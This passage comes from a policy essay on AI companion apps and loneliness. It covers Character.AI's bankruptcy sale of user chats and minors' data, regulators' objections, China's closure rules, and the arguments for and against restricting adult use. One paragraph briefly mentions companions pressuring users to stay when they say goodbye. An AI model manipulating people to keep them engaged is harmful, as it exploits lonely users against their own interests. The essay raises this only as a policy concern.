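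Grief is a real harm, and a government that takes loneliness seriously should count it. But it doesn't show that the companions had been good for these users overall, because people also grieve for relationships that were isolating them. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether these users were seeing more of other people by the autumn, which would help show whether the companions had been displacing human contact.

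### What happens to users when a provider fails

Companions can also disappear or change hands because the company runs out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set about selling its assets, including the app, the characters and what users had said to them.

If 30% of those users' 120 minutes a day on the app would otherwise have gone to socialising, as in the central example for a whole country, each would be giving up 36 minutes of socialising a day, slightly more than the average American does. The true share is probably lower, but many of these users would still lose a large part of their daily routine if the app closed.

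In November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as its opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors. The $10 million contract depended on a court order that would let users' chats move to the buyer without further consent from anyone. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Character.AI's assurances in the contract about privacy consents and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules afterwards.

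The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's planned auction of user data. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included locations and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, quotes California's attorney general as saying that the company had promised users it wouldn't sell their data. The states also argued in bankruptcy court that anyone taking over the platform would have to provide the safeguards in their companion laws, which cover suicide and disclosure. The court ordered an independent ombudsman to review the privacy consequences of any sale, according to Bot Mutiny.

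Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling to a data buyer. It said chats would move so that people could keep their characters and histories without interruption, but under-18s' accounts and data would not. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

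The company has a point about continuity. Deleting every chat would protect users' secrets, but it would also erase what made each companion familiar, much as happened to Qwen's users. An adult who talks to the same character every night may well prefer an unknown owner to losing that character. Others would be horrified, and the obvious way to find out what each user wants is to ask before moving anything.

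Leaving out minors' accounts also doesn't address all of the states' concerns. They wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but a user who joined at 15 and is now 19 appears to count as an adult. The states also fear that a new owner could reverse the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which was the company's own decision. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) dates the ban to 2025.

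China's rules give users some protection when a companion service closes or is sold. Companies must announce a closure in advance where they can, let users copy or delete their chats, and get explicit consent before passing those chats to a third party unless the law provides otherwise. Neither SB 243 nor New York's companion law covers a closure or a sale. This gap also matters for public programmes, because a robot that depends on its maker's servers may stop talking when the maker goes out of business. A woman who can't manage the stairs would then lose the robot's conversation and be as isolated as before.

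### What each position implies

Someone who believes that companions relieve loneliness would extend programmes like New York's to people who have little other company. They would regulate providers mainly for reliability, requiring them to give notice before closing and to let users take their chats elsewhere. But this person has no large trial showing that the relief lasts. If it fades within a day, as De Freitas and colleagues' figures suggest, an agency should know that it is paying for short-term relief.

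People who think AI companions displace human contact would want limits on use, a ban on companions pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, and more money for cafés, libraries and clubs. But the best experimental evidence for harm concerns a use that companion laws don't cover. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and China's rules exempt work assistants and question-answering. If everyday help isolates people, restricting companion apps will miss most of the problem.

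If companions help some people and harm others, it makes sense to treat users differently. China does this mostly by age, with special rules for minors and older people. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, object that the rules identify vulnerable people by a single criterion, and propose also considering mental state. The current rules give extra warnings to a happy older woman with family nearby but no special protection to an isolated man of 35.

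The proposal is reasonable in principle, but researchers don't agree on whom to protect. In Guangzhou, the older people with the fewest ties seemed to gain most from AI companionship, whereas the Chinese students in Hu's study gained only if they already had support. Sorting users by mental state also requires a company to identify and record who is lonely or unwell. Character.AI's risk scores were such a record, and they were later listed for sale.

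### Leaving adults to choose

One argument against restricting adults' use of AI companions is that a regulator can't tell whether an hour with Replika replaced dinner with friends or a television rerun, whereas the user usually can. The average effects in experiments are small, and governments don't ration television, which takes up far more of people's time and does no more for their friendships. The Chinese closures also show how a blunt restriction can hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

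Two objections have some force. Users may not notice that they are slowly losing friends, and those friends never agreed to lose their company. But people also let friendships lapse when they marry, have children or take a demanding job, and governments don't force them to keep seeing their friends. The loss to friends is a better reason to fund better places to meet than to regulate how people spend their evenings.

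The argument is much weaker for children, and it works for adults only if they can choose freely. They need to know that they're talking to software, which the American laws already cover. They also need to be able to leave without resistance, which those laws don't cover, and to have a say in who holds their conversations. Character.AI's contract left that last decision to the buyer and the court.
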